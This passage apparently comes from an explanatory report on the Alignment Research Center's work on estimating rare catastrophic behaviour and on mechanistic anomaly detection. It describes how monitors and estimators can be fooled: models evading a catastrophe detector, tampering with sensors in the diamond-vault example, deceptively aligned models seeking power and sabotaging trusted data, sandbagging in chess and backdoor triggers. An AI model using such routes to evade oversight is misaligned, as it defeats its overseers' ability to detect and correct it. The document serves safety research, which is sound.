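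Training produces networks that are far from typical random instances, so a second form of the principle gives the estimator some help. The Alignment Research Center states it for a network M with weights θ that takes a context c and an input x. The estimator G must find the average output over all x for a given c. It receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the structure in the weights, which ARC also calls advice. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π of at most about the same length as θ, such that:

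- G takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
- G's average squared error over random contexts is at most ε² times the average variance of M(c, x) over x. This is the error of a sampler that uses 1/ε² inputs.
- G is mechanistic.

Without the context, π could just contain the answer. The same explanation has to work for every context, so it must describe the network in a way that helps answer many different questions. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because a particular context might encode a complicated program that π contains no information about.

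Winer illustrates the third condition by scoring numbers +1 if they have an even count of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd count. If 1,000 random numbers below 2^30 have a total score of 40, a sampler estimates the average as 0.04, while the mechanistic estimate is 40/2^30, or about 4 × 10^(−8). The mechanistic estimate is better here because the true average is very close to zero and a total of 40 is ordinary sampling error. A mechanistic estimator may still choose its numbers at random, because the condition forbids only the assumption that unchecked numbers resemble checked ones.

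The same rule can make a mechanistic estimate much worse. If a function of n bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, and nothing explains why, ARC's estimator should return 100/2^n, while a sampler would return 1. ARC believes that if the function always outputs 1, there is a short explanation for it, but the estimate stays near zero until the estimator receives that explanation.

### A weak guarantee for rare events

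ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some behaviour has no structure to explain. Suppose a function of 100 bits depends only on the first ten, and its outputs on their 1,024 settings look like coin tosses. An explanation can use the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but the estimator must then check settings one by one and count each unchecked setting as 1/2. With time for 512 checks, its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.2 points for 512 random samples.

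For rare events, matching the accuracy of sampling guarantees very little. Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10^(−9) and the estimator may use as much compute as 10,000 runs. The principle allows a squared error of 10^(−9)/10,000 = 10^(−13), or a typical error of about 3 × 10^(−7). That is 300 times the probability itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would meet the accuracy requirement.

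ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. For example, suppose the detector flags an output only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can measure the three rates with about three million samples and multiply them to get 10^(−18), which would take about 10^18 samples to measure directly. Low probability estimation depends on such gains being common, which is a further conjecture that the matching sampling principle does not imply.

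### What training changes

One of the first problems ARC solved under the principle was estimating how often a random direction lies on the positive side of every one of several random planes through the origin. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time, and after each one replaces the function built so far with the closest low-degree polynomial. ARC believes a version also works when the planes' orientations share one preferred direction, but has no solution for planes that a learning algorithm has chosen.

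Cumulant propagation has a similar limit, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important. There are far too many to track, so the estimator needs advice about which ones matter. ARC wants an algorithm that updates this advice after every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It has not yet found a way to do the update.

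The "train and explain" form of the principle makes this requirement precise. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that starts from the same random seed, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces a good enough π. The error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total compute would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

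The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. Nothing in the final weights explains that average, but an algorithm that followed the search can still report it.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

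ARC's leading idea is that the advice should contain a compressed description of the weights. In a constructed example, a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights. Each weight is the product of two numbers, one for its row and one for its column, plus random noise. These 2,000 row and column numbers contain all the structure. An estimator that has them can treat the weights as a random draw from a known distribution centred on the products, and apply a method that works for typical draws.

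This separates structure from randomness, which Kolmogorov complexity does not do. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a random string has about the highest possible value, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. Sophistication measures only the structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is typical. Winer suggests using versions of these measures that limit how long the program may run.

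ARC doubts that compression will work in exactly this form. A network might first apply a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator would then need a compressed description of the function's output rather than of the weights. It is also unclear whether an explaining algorithm could always find a compression as quickly as training creates the structure.

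ARC has partly worked out the theory for one trained case. The network has a very wide hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the second layer. ARC approximates the input to the final activation function with a polynomial and supplies the coefficients as advice, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn during training. An infinite sum then gives the cumulants needed for the estimate. If the hidden layer is wide enough relative to the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time allowed. For narrower layers, ARC was still looking for a faster method. *Competing with sampling* reports no measurements for either case.

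### Trained networks with fewer than 500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows more clearly how far these methods have come. The networks ARC has studied most are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one number at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. Their task is to report the position of the second-largest number. The inputs are standard Gaussians, and the quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy.

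| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that can compete |

The smallest network takes two numbers, so each possible input is a point on a plane. The network divides this plane into six regions and computes a weighted difference of the two numbers in each. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2^11, which tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line where the numbers are equal. The network is wrong only in the two thin wedges between that boundary and the line. Together the wedges cover an angle of about 1/2^11 radians out of 2π, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2^11), or 1 in 13,000. Calculating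 this takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures how much surprising information the explanation had to take from the weights. It counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparisons in the four safe regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The total is 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to do that much selection to produce the network. On this measure, ARC considers the network fully understood.

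Checking every region this way soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work by treating nearly symmetrical parts as identical. A single estimate could be right by luck, so they added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the altered networks.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC identified what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it by. Others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% of answers right. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections that make this kind of analysis difficult, and the approximation errors grow for more complicated units. ARC could not turn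 its partial understanding into an accuracy estimate that competes with sampling, and says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

Christiano wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. Another commenter claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but kept the code private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

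Depth makes estimation harder even in untrained networks. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve estimates for random networks, acknowledging that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. A contestant using the name jamesrahenry reports that purely analytic methods lost to methods that ran the network on carefully spread inputs. In the contestant's own tests, analytic methods and sampling performed almost equally well at that size, and analytic methods could handle greater depth in wider networks.

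This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which compares the best possible estimator with plain random sampling. But ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, and the best ones published so far still use it. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announces networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, a shape that should suit analytic methods better. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

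### Lowering the estimated risk

If a reliable estimator existed, developers could use it to reduce a model's catastrophic risk as well as measure it. In relaxed adversarial training, an adversary only has to find a distribution of inputs D on which the estimated risk is high, rather than a specific catastrophic input. The adversary adjusts D to raise the estimate of P(C(M(x)) = 1), and the developers adjust M's weights to lower it. They continue until the adversary can no longer find a distribution with an unacceptable estimate.

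Training against the estimate could remove a failure that nobody has observed. In one version of Hilton's example, a model waits until 2032 and misbehaves only when three neurons are active together. Training on sampled inputs would probably not change the harmful branch, because none of them would trigger it. But the estimated risk is the product of the three neurons' activation rates, so it depends on each neuron's weights, and halving any one of these rates would halve the estimate. Training can therefore weaken the branch without an example of the harmful behavior, provided that the loss gives enough weight to such small probabilities.

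ARC also proposes mechanistic training, which replaces the usual loss on sampled inputs with a mechanistic estimate of the loss. Training this way might reduce a network's everyday performance somewhat in order to avoid a rare catastrophe. In ARC's distillation trial on small networks, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Christiano describes the broader aim as a loss that covers what a model would do in situations developers can't reproduce in the lab.

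Training against an estimate makes a model safer only while the estimate and the true risk fall together. Suppose a model acts catastrophically when a certain condition holds, on 1 input in 1,000. Training could add a second circuit that detects the same condition in a different way, so that the model acts catastrophically only when both circuits detect it. The true rate would stay at 1 in 1,000. An estimator that treated the two circuits as independent would put the rate at one in a million, and a third circuit would reduce the estimate to one in a billion. Gradient descent would favour these changes as strongly as it favours real improvements, even without any deceptive intent in the model.

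Matolcsi calls this danger Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The adversary can exploit errors too, because it looks for distributions with high estimates and so tends to find those where the estimator overstates the risk. The developers may then spend their effort on dangers that don't exist.

The train-and-explain form of the principle addresses this in theory, because it requires a single estimator that works for every training algorithm, including one that trains against that estimator. The explaining algorithm would have to detect the second circuit as training built it and supply advice that leads the estimator to treat both circuits as one. Even then, the principle would guarantee only that the estimator is as accurate as sampling, which doesn't help with a risk of one in a billion. The distillation trial did not involve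 rare events or an adversary, so it is weak evidence about whether an estimator would stay accurate when a model is trained against it.

### Building the catastrophe detector

The estimate also depends on the catastrophe detector C. ARC suggests building C from many copies of a weaker model that developers trust, such as GPT-5, working together to investigate whether an output is suspicious. Christiano describes the estimator's task as predicting how likely it is that something would look "horribly wrong" if he investigated. The investigation can be slow and expensive because nobody has to run it on every output, but the estimator has to analyse the detector's reasoning as well as the model's.

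Such a detector may miss catastrophes. If M causes a certain kind of catastrophe at rate p, and C flags that kind with probability q, the flagged rate is p × q. With p at 10^(−6) and q at 1 in 1,000, the flagged rate is 10^(−9). A good estimator could still detect this rate, and training could lower it. If q is zero, the catastrophe adds nothing to the estimate, which gives training no signal to remove it. Training can also reduce p × q by lowering q, so that M causes catastrophes that C doesn't flag. The more capable M is compared with C, the more ways there are to do this.

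C may also flag harmless outputs. Suppose it does so at a rate of 10^(−7) in the same example. Real catastrophes then make up only about 1% of the outputs C flags, so removing all of them would barely change the estimate. Training would mostly teach M to avoid harmless outputs that look alarming, which could make M less useful without making it much safer.

ARC hopes to use mechanistic anomaly detection to catch the catastrophes that C misses. A second detector, A, would flag any input that C passes for an unusual reason, and training would lower the chance that either detector raises a flag. For this to work, C must be robust enough that M can fool it only deliberately. Adding A would not correct C's false alarms, and A would produce some of its own.

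### From one forward pass to a long task

Most of the methods so far estimate the result of a single forward pass, one trip through the network from input to output. A chatbot makes a separate pass for every token it writes. If it has 100 layers and writes a 10,000-token chain of thought before its answer, an estimator that works layer by layer must take a million steps instead of 100.

Each pass also ends in a discrete choice of one token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A tiny change in the activations can change that choice and the rest of the text, so a smooth approximation such as a Gaussian may fit badly. The detector's reasoning poses the same problem. An estimator might have to establish that whenever C's chain of thought starts by treating a harmless output as suspicious, it ends by classifying that output as harmless.

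This might not be much harder than the original problem, because a single pass through a large model probably already involves abstract concepts. An estimator that could handle one pass would need to represent those concepts, and might be able to follow them through a longer text. However, ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than ordinary ones, because reusing weights allows far more complicated structure to arise. A chatbot writing a chain of thought reuses all its weights at every token, so it may be harder to estimate for the same reason.

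Chess would be a simpler test of whether an estimator can follow many steps. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that a good explanation should predict how often one chess program beats another from a given position, using less compute than playing the games would take. Chess avoids the problem of an unknown input distribution, but he expects a chess program to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

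Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is to turn ten random words into a story ending in a death threat, a problem that combines most of these difficulties. If each word of a 100-word story had only ten plausible options, there would be 10^100 possible stories, a great many of which could lead to the threat. Those that do need not share any condition inside the model that an estimator could identify. Sampling from a steered copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues did for harmful answers, would probably find only some of them.

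Even a proof of the matching sampling principle would not answer his question. If the true probability were one in a trillion, an estimate of zero would satisfy the principle's error bound for any budget below a trillion runs.

The question is a stronger objection to estimating accidents than to detecting deception. If a model makes a threat as part of a plan, an estimator might locate the decision behind it, but a story that drifts into a threat may involve no such decision. Accidents still matter for detecting deception, because if the estimated probability of an accidental catastrophe is uncertain by one in 100 million, a deliberate catastrophe with a probability of one in ten billion can go unnoticed.

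### Matolcsi's criticisms and the results of 2026

Winer points out that Matolcsi's critique predates most of the work that ARC now considers central. When Matolcsi asked whether low probability estimation works at all, he could cite only a mathematical result in a toy setting and Wu and Hilton's experiment. Parulekar and Liu have since reversed that experiment's ranking by using different scoring. Wu and colleagues have also shown that, in random networks, cumulant propagation can estimate the probabilities of some events that are too rare to sample with the same compute.

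His criticisms of the larger plan still apply, because the 2026 results involve either random networks or small language models with artificial inputs. ARC wrote in 2026 that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". No result yet shows that an adversary can find realistic distributions on which a model might misbehave, or that an estimator stays accurate when a model is trained against it. The problem of triggers such as the factors of RSA-2048 also remains unsolved.

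Matolcsi nevertheless thinks relaxed adversarial training could be promising. He recommends testing it now with much simpler tools than the estimator ARC has in mind, since even a rough estimate might help developers find failures too rare for a red team to trigger.

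## Deciding whether an output arose for the usual reason

In mechanistic anomaly detection, a monitor examines each input as it arrives, so nobody has to anticipate a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048. But the monitor needs a rule for deciding whether the model produced its output in the usual way. Christiano proposed one in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on anomaly detection, using the example of the diamond in the vault.

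### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Christiano starts with a function f that runs a model on an input and measures some property of the output. For the vault, f could be 1 when the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and 0 when it doesn't. Across a set of trusted inputs, f varies around its mean, and an explanation of the model should account for this variation. When a new input x* arrives, the question is how much of the difference

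f(x*) − (mean of f)

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on trusted data, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of the trusted cases, so f has a mean of 0.5. On a new input, the model predicts that the diamond will appear, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain. The usual reason accounts for all of this difference if the model predicts this because the diamond will be there, and for none of it if the model predicts this because a thief will feed the cameras an old recording.

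A model can handle an input in the usual way even if the input looks unusual, and the reverse is also possible. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano describes a program that tests whether a number n is prime by checking whether x^n and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes pass for every whole number x, and so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which looks much like any other three-digit number but passes for a different reason from the primes around it. A thousand-digit prime would look strange to someone who had tested only three-digit numbers, but it would pass for the usual reason.

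Christiano suggests similar cases for language models. A model might write that a character screams because it represents the character as either frightened or excited. If every scream in the trusted data came from fear, a detector should flag one that comes from excitement, even though the model writes the same word.

### Leaving out the suspicious reasons

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear. Tampering may be one of them even in carefully chosen trusted data, because the model may give it some small probability. Nobody has labelled the reasons as good or bad. Christiano's algorithm therefore considers every plausible way of separating them:

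1. Find an explanation for the behaviour on trusted data.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that comes from bad reasons there.
3. Consider sub-explanations, which keep some of the explanation's mechanisms and leave out the rest. Call a sub-explanation plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data.
4. On a new input, work out how much of the behaviour each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the input's score, and a low score means a possible anomaly.

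The sub-explanation that keeps exactly the good reasons is always plausibly good, since the bad reasons add up to less than ε. The monitor can't identify that sub-explanation, so it treats an output as anomalous if any plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for it.

In this constructed example, the diamond appears on camera for five reasons, and only one of them applies in any given case.

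| Why the diamond appears | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | 90% |
| A guard enters and leaves the diamond alone | 7% |
| A cleaner lifts the diamond and puts it back | 2.96% |
| An earthquake shakes the vault but the diamond stays put | 0.03% |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

If ε is 0.02%, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out tampering but none of the other reasons. When an earthquake strikes, every plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for the picture, so the score is 1. When somebody tampers with the cameras, the sub-explanation without tampering accounts for none of the picture, so the score is 0.

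| ε | What a sub-explanation can leave out | Earthquake | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| 0.02% | Tampering | Passes | Flagged |
| 0.05% | Tampering, the earthquake or both | Flagged | Flagged |

With ε at 0.05%, the monitor raises a false alarm about earthquakes, which are harmless but rare. With ε at 0.005%, it misses the tampering. It avoids both mistakes only if ε is above the total rate of the bad reasons and below the rate of the rarest good one.

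A false alarm on 3 inputs in 10,000 may be tolerable, but rare reasons can together account for many inputs. Christiano considers a model with a billion equally common reasons for predicting that an object will stay where it is, and an ε of one in a billion. A sub-explanation can then leave out any one of these reasons, so every input scores 0, including ordinary ones.

He considers this kind of failure manageable. Developers could make ε smaller by preparing the trusted data more carefully. They could also ask the AI for a large batch of plans that succeed for the usual mix of reasons. Leaving out one of those reasons would then affect only about a billionth of the batch, whereas leaving out tampering would affect every plan in a batch that relied on it.

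The algorithm also needs a limit on what counts as a sub-explanation. If a sub-explanation could leave out "whatever happened at 3:07 on Tuesday", the monitor could exclude any new input while losing almost none of the explanation, and it would flag everything. Christiano wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. Cumulant propagation may allow this, because its estimates are sums of separate terms.

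Charlie Steiner, a commenter, suspected that the monitor would have to be a second AI, which might need a third AI to check it. Christiano replied that finding an explanation and then finding a sub-explanation that fails on the new input are both search problems, and that a program can verify the answers. That would remove the need to trust whatever did the searching. Such verification depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC still lacks.

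### Good outcomes reached by new means

The false alarms become much more serious when the world changes. The diamond can appear safe in three ways:

- **No theft:** nobody tries to steal it.
- **Prevented theft:** somebody tries, and the AI stops them.
- **Tampering:** somebody steals it and makes the sensors show that it is still there.

Christiano's post says that the method may work "too well". Suppose the trusted data contain no attempted thefts. If the AI then stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond appears safe for a reason that played no part in the trusted data. The monitor may therefore treat the defence as no less suspicious than tampering.

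Another commenter, Vaniver, thought this was the typical case, because people want advanced AI to do things nobody has done before. If an AI found a safe cure for a cancer, for instance, there would be no trusted example of a patient recovering because of that cure. Christiano agreed that the patient could stay healthy for a new reason, as long as the patient appeared healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy.

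Xu made the same distinction when he spoke to Filan (2023). The AI should be free to keep the diamond in the vault by any means, but the cameras should show the diamond only because it is there. If a meteor threatens the Earth, people will want the AI to try something drastic to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both actions are unprecedented, so a monitor that only detects new reasoning would flag both.

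One option is to leave the AI's planning out of f, so that the monitor examines only a plan's predicted consequences and how they lead to a picture of a diamond. This avoids flagging a plan just because the AI thought of it in a new way. But the monitor could still flag a plan to build a wall, because a wall keeps the diamond safe in a different way from there being no robbers.

A monitor that flags every new mechanism could still be useful if the world changes slowly. In Xu's version, developers keep a list of mechanisms from the trusted data, inspect anything that isn't on it, and add whatever proves harmless. This could catch a model that suddenly starts acting against its developers, if they can recognise what they find and have time to respond. It would not help with tampering too sophisticated for any inspector to recognise.

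### Comparing two sensors

Christiano's proposed fix adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and traces both sensors' readings back to their nearest common cause. If there was no theft, or a theft was prevented, that cause is the diamond being safe. If a robber tampered with the sensors, the nearest common cause is further back, in the robber's actions, because the robber has to tamper with each sensor.

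Xu uses a numerical example to show how a monitor might find this point. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, so each sensor shows it about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would show it 25% of the time. Both actually show it about 50% of the time, because they have a common cause. Any good explanation of the trusted data must include this common cause.

Now suppose that when the vault is empty, each sensor independently shows a diamond by mistake 1 time in 1,000, so both do so 1 time in a million. An explanation can leave out these double errors and still account for all but about a millionth of the trusted cases in which both sensors show a diamond. But if somebody manipulates both sensors, they agree entirely because of the part that the explanation leaves out.

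The repaired algorithm uses this contrast. It starts with the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors show a diamond, and keeps those that also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among these, it searches for the one that accounts least well for both sensors showing a diamond together.

If the AI prevents a theft, a sub-explanation needs the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to account for either sensor's reading. It also needs the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement to explain the trusted data. Together these links explain why both sensors show a diamond, so the plan passes. If somebody tampers with the sensors, a sub-explanation can include the separate effects on the camera and the plate but leave out their joint effect, which is too rare to matter on the trusted data. The plan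 then gets a low score.

| How the diamond appears safe | One sensor, no thefts in trusted data | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | Passes | Passes |
| Prevented theft | May be flagged | Should pass |
| Tampering | Should be flagged | Should be flagged |

The method relies on explanations that don't have to include every logical consequence of their parts. An explanation can therefore account for each sensor being on without accounting for both being on, which Xu acknowledged sounds contradictory. Similarly, ARC suggested that an estimator could track averages without making them fully consistent.

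Xu gives an example with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. A planner that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will tamper with them for $2 rather than build the wall for $3. The repaired monitor should reject the tampering plan and accept the wall.

Filan objected that tampering has a common cause too, since the AI wants both sensors to show a diamond. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so an explanation has to trace how the AI's action affects each sensor. He conceded that this part was confusing. If the AI was already trying to make things look good in the trusted cases, developers need another reason to believe those cases are clean. Xu suggested comparing the AI with an untrained network, whose random actions could not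 be a coordinated deception.

Developers would also need sensors that have nothing in common except the diamond. If both readings pass through one computer before anyone sees them, their causes meet at the computer instead of at the diamond. A robber who hacks the computer produces readings through the same final causal links as genuine readings, and a sub-explanation can't leave those links out. The monitor would therefore accept the readings even though the diamond is gone. Engineers face the same problem when they look for common causes of failure in backup equipment.

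New sensors create a further difficulty, because a monitor trained on five cameras will not account for a sixth that the AI helps to install. Xu suggested making such changes gradually, using the old cameras to check new trusted cases, and then retraining with all six. In 2022 Christiano wrote that ARC had mostly set the two-sensor method aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

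### Tampering by halves

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, describes a related idea that ARC considered, based on the fact that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors showing an inconsistent picture. Suppose a plan consists of many separate actions, and a predictor can forecast what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of them. Removing half the actions from an honest plan might let the robber succeed, but all the cameras would then show an empty vault. If the plan involves tampering, removing half the actions might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty stand. The monitor would reject a plan if carrying out any subset of its actions would make the cameras disagree in this way.

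A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, but Matolcsi expects a reasonably efficient search could find the revealing ones. He is more concerned that the AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Taking only half of the hiring steps would probably lead to either complete tampering or none, and the cameras would agree either way.

ARC might answer by removing parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. The explanation of why the plan works might include separate facts about what the hired people will do to each camera, and leaving one out would reveal the inconsistency. Matolcsi never understood how this would work in general. An honest defence also depends on many facts, such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear what the cameras would show if the explanation left out that fact.

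The test can also reject an honest plan. Suppose a robber tries to tamper with every camera, and the AI protects both the cameras and the diamond. Removing half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras exposed to the robber, so their footage no longer matches the footage from the others. The monitor would flag the AI for tampering that the AI was trying to prevent. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

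Matolcsi thought ARC added the idea after realising that its original proposal failed in new situations, though he invited corrections from anyone who knew the history. The 2022 post already tried to expose tampering by leaving links out of an explanation, so the two-sensor repair contains at least the beginnings of the idea. But he is right that there is no algorithm for it. He supports simpler experiments that don't need a theory of explanation, such as adding noise to a model's activations to see whether it reveals signs of deception.

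### Safe distillation

Much of the difficulty so far comes from deciding what should count as an anomaly. ARC often studied an easier problem, safe distillation, which uses a trusted model to define anomalies. The trusted model, T, answers questions reliably but slowly, perhaps by writing long chains of thought. Developers train a faster model, U, to give the same answers. They worry that U will match T during training and then give different, harmful answers after release. An anomaly is an answer from U that differs from the one T would give, and the task is to detect it in about the time U takes to run.

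A fast detector would make T practical to use. Suppose T takes 1,000 times as long as U and the detector flags 1 input in 1,000. Running T on only the flagged inputs would take about as long as running U on every input.

Such a detector could exist in principle, because if U learned to match T on these tasks, it probably still computes something close to T's answer even when it outputs a different one. The detector would have to find that answer inside U. ARC's rough idea, as Matolcsi understood it, was to look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T.

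He doubts that such parts exist in general. In his example, U is a strong chess network and T is minimax, which chooses a move by searching every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, and the detector has to flag when U plays badly on purpose. But minimax consists of very many simple comparisons, while U recognises patterns in the position, so there is no reason to expect any of U's activations to correspond to a particular part of the minimax search.

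The example is extreme, since nobody could run minimax on a full game of chess to produce answers for training U. Matolcsi thinks more realistic cases would be nearly as hard. U might answer in a single forward pass, while T reasons for pages, searches the web or consults people. An explanation of why they usually agree would then have to include facts about search results and human advisers, so it would face the same difficulties with real-world inputs as low probability estimation. Knowing exactly what counts as an anomaly makes it possible to score a detector, but gives little guidance on how to build one.

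### One motive for good and bad conduct

Deceptive alignment raises a different question about what counts as usual. A deceptive model seeks power both when it behaves well in training and when it later betrays its developers. If the usual reason for its behaviour is "this action serves my long-term aims", then the betrayal happens for the usual reason too.

Christiano's answer resembles Xu's about the model that checks the date every day. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn against its developers, and always tells the truth on trusted inputs. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model does on trusted data. If the model later decides to lie, this sub-explanation can't account for the lie, so the monitor flags it.

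The definition of the task supports this answer, because a motive that is the same on every input can't by itself explain why the model's behaviour on one input differs from the average. Something else must have changed, such as the model's belief about whether it would succeed, and the monitor should check whether that change was one of the usual sources of variation.

The answer is less convincing if the model never makes a separate decision about whether to be honest. Suppose it scores every possible answer, honest or dishonest, by how much influence it expects to gain, and gives the one with the highest score. On trusted inputs, the highest-scoring answer is always honest, and the scores determine which honest answer the model gives. Any sub-explanation that left out the scoring would therefore fail to account for the model's ordinary answers. When a dishonest answer eventually gets the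 highest score, the same process explains it.

If a monitor accepts a model's answers on larger numbers because the model adds them in the usual way, it has similar grounds for accepting this dishonest answer. A sub-explanation could include a rule that the winning answer is always honest, but that comes close to sorting individual cases into good and bad, which the algorithm must rule out.

Vikrant Varma suggested in the comments on Christiano's post that a model that had read the post might let its deceptive reasoning affect its outputs during training, so that any explanation of its normal behaviour would have to include that reasoning. Christiano, who wasn't sure he fully understood the example, replied that the explanation could replace the model's decision with a constant. This works if the deceptive reasoning always reaches the same conclusion in training, but not if it reaches different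 conclusions that lead to different harmless outputs.

Matolcsi doubts that a suitable boundary exists between usual and unusual reasons. A narrow definition of "usual" would produce constant false alarms in new situations, while a broad one would count the betrayal as usual. He adds that a deceptive model may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in the trusted data. If 1 trusted case in 1,000 contains such an act, ε has to be above 0.1%, and the monitor may then flag any harmless reason rarer than that. If the developers don't know about the sabotage and choose a smaller ε, the monitor may accept a larger betrayal that uses the same mechanism.

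### A hope without a conjecture

The mechanisms inside a model may not match the concepts people use. Ramana Kumar suggested in a comment that a model's concept of an object staying in place might agree with ours on every trusted input and then fail on a new one. The usual explanation of the model's prediction would still apply, even though the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that the monitor would flag the input if even one plausibly good sub-explanation failed. He thought a real counterexample might be impossible, but asked people to look for one.

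Kumar also argued that the proposal couldn't be proved wrong. He reasoned that if a model "knows" that the diamond is gone, the usual explanation by definition no longer applies, so nothing could count as a counterexample. Christiano disagreed, saying that people could look for cases where a model clearly distinguishes two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. If ARC can define and find explanations, researchers could also test whether those explanations detect real tampering. Until then, both the proposal and the possible counterexamples rely on an informal idea of what an explanation is.

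Christiano did ask a more precise question, which is whether an efficient algorithm can always tell which of two clearly different mechanisms produced a program's output. One can in every case he knew of, including the prime test. For 561, computing powers of 2 by repeated squaring gives a remainder of 67 at one step and 1 at the next. This can't happen with a prime, because only 1 and −1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1. A small change to the test therefore separates the primes from the Carmichael numbers.

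He didn't know whether this was a lucky fact about numbers or part of a general rule. Even if the rule holds, the algorithm may be hard to find. Suppose somebody scrambles a program that outputs 1 whenever either of two conditions is true. An algorithm that unscrambles the program can tell which condition was responsible, but there may be no practical way to find that algorithm from the scrambled program.

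ARC has become less committed to the problem since then. In 2022 it devoted about a third of its research to using explanations to detect anomalies. In 2023 Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of it would work, but he expected that if part of it worked, most of it would. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from late 2024, still described anomaly detection as the most promising way to tell a model's mechanisms apart.

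By June 2026, when Winer wrote *A Mike's-Eye View* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), work on mechanistic anomaly detection was mostly on hold. It still had no well-defined conjecture behind it, whereas low probability estimation has the matching sampling principle to test. Winer couldn't begin to explain how a working method for anomaly detection would operate, and he didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but they were first trying to understand why models perform well at all.

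In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a similar reason for the delay. He still believes explanations could help developers train models based on what causes good results, and not only on the results. But he expects finding any explanations at all to be the main obstacle, so ARC has spent little time on how to use them.

Researchers can test anomaly detectors without waiting for a theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

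## Detecting planted triggers: what theory allows and what tests show

To score an anomaly detector, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model produced its output in the usual way. Backdoors provide such cases because whoever plants one knows that the model uses a different mechanism on inputs that carry the trigger, and knows which inputs those are. They can therefore check whether the detector classified each input correctly, even though, as Erik Jenner points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, there is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism.

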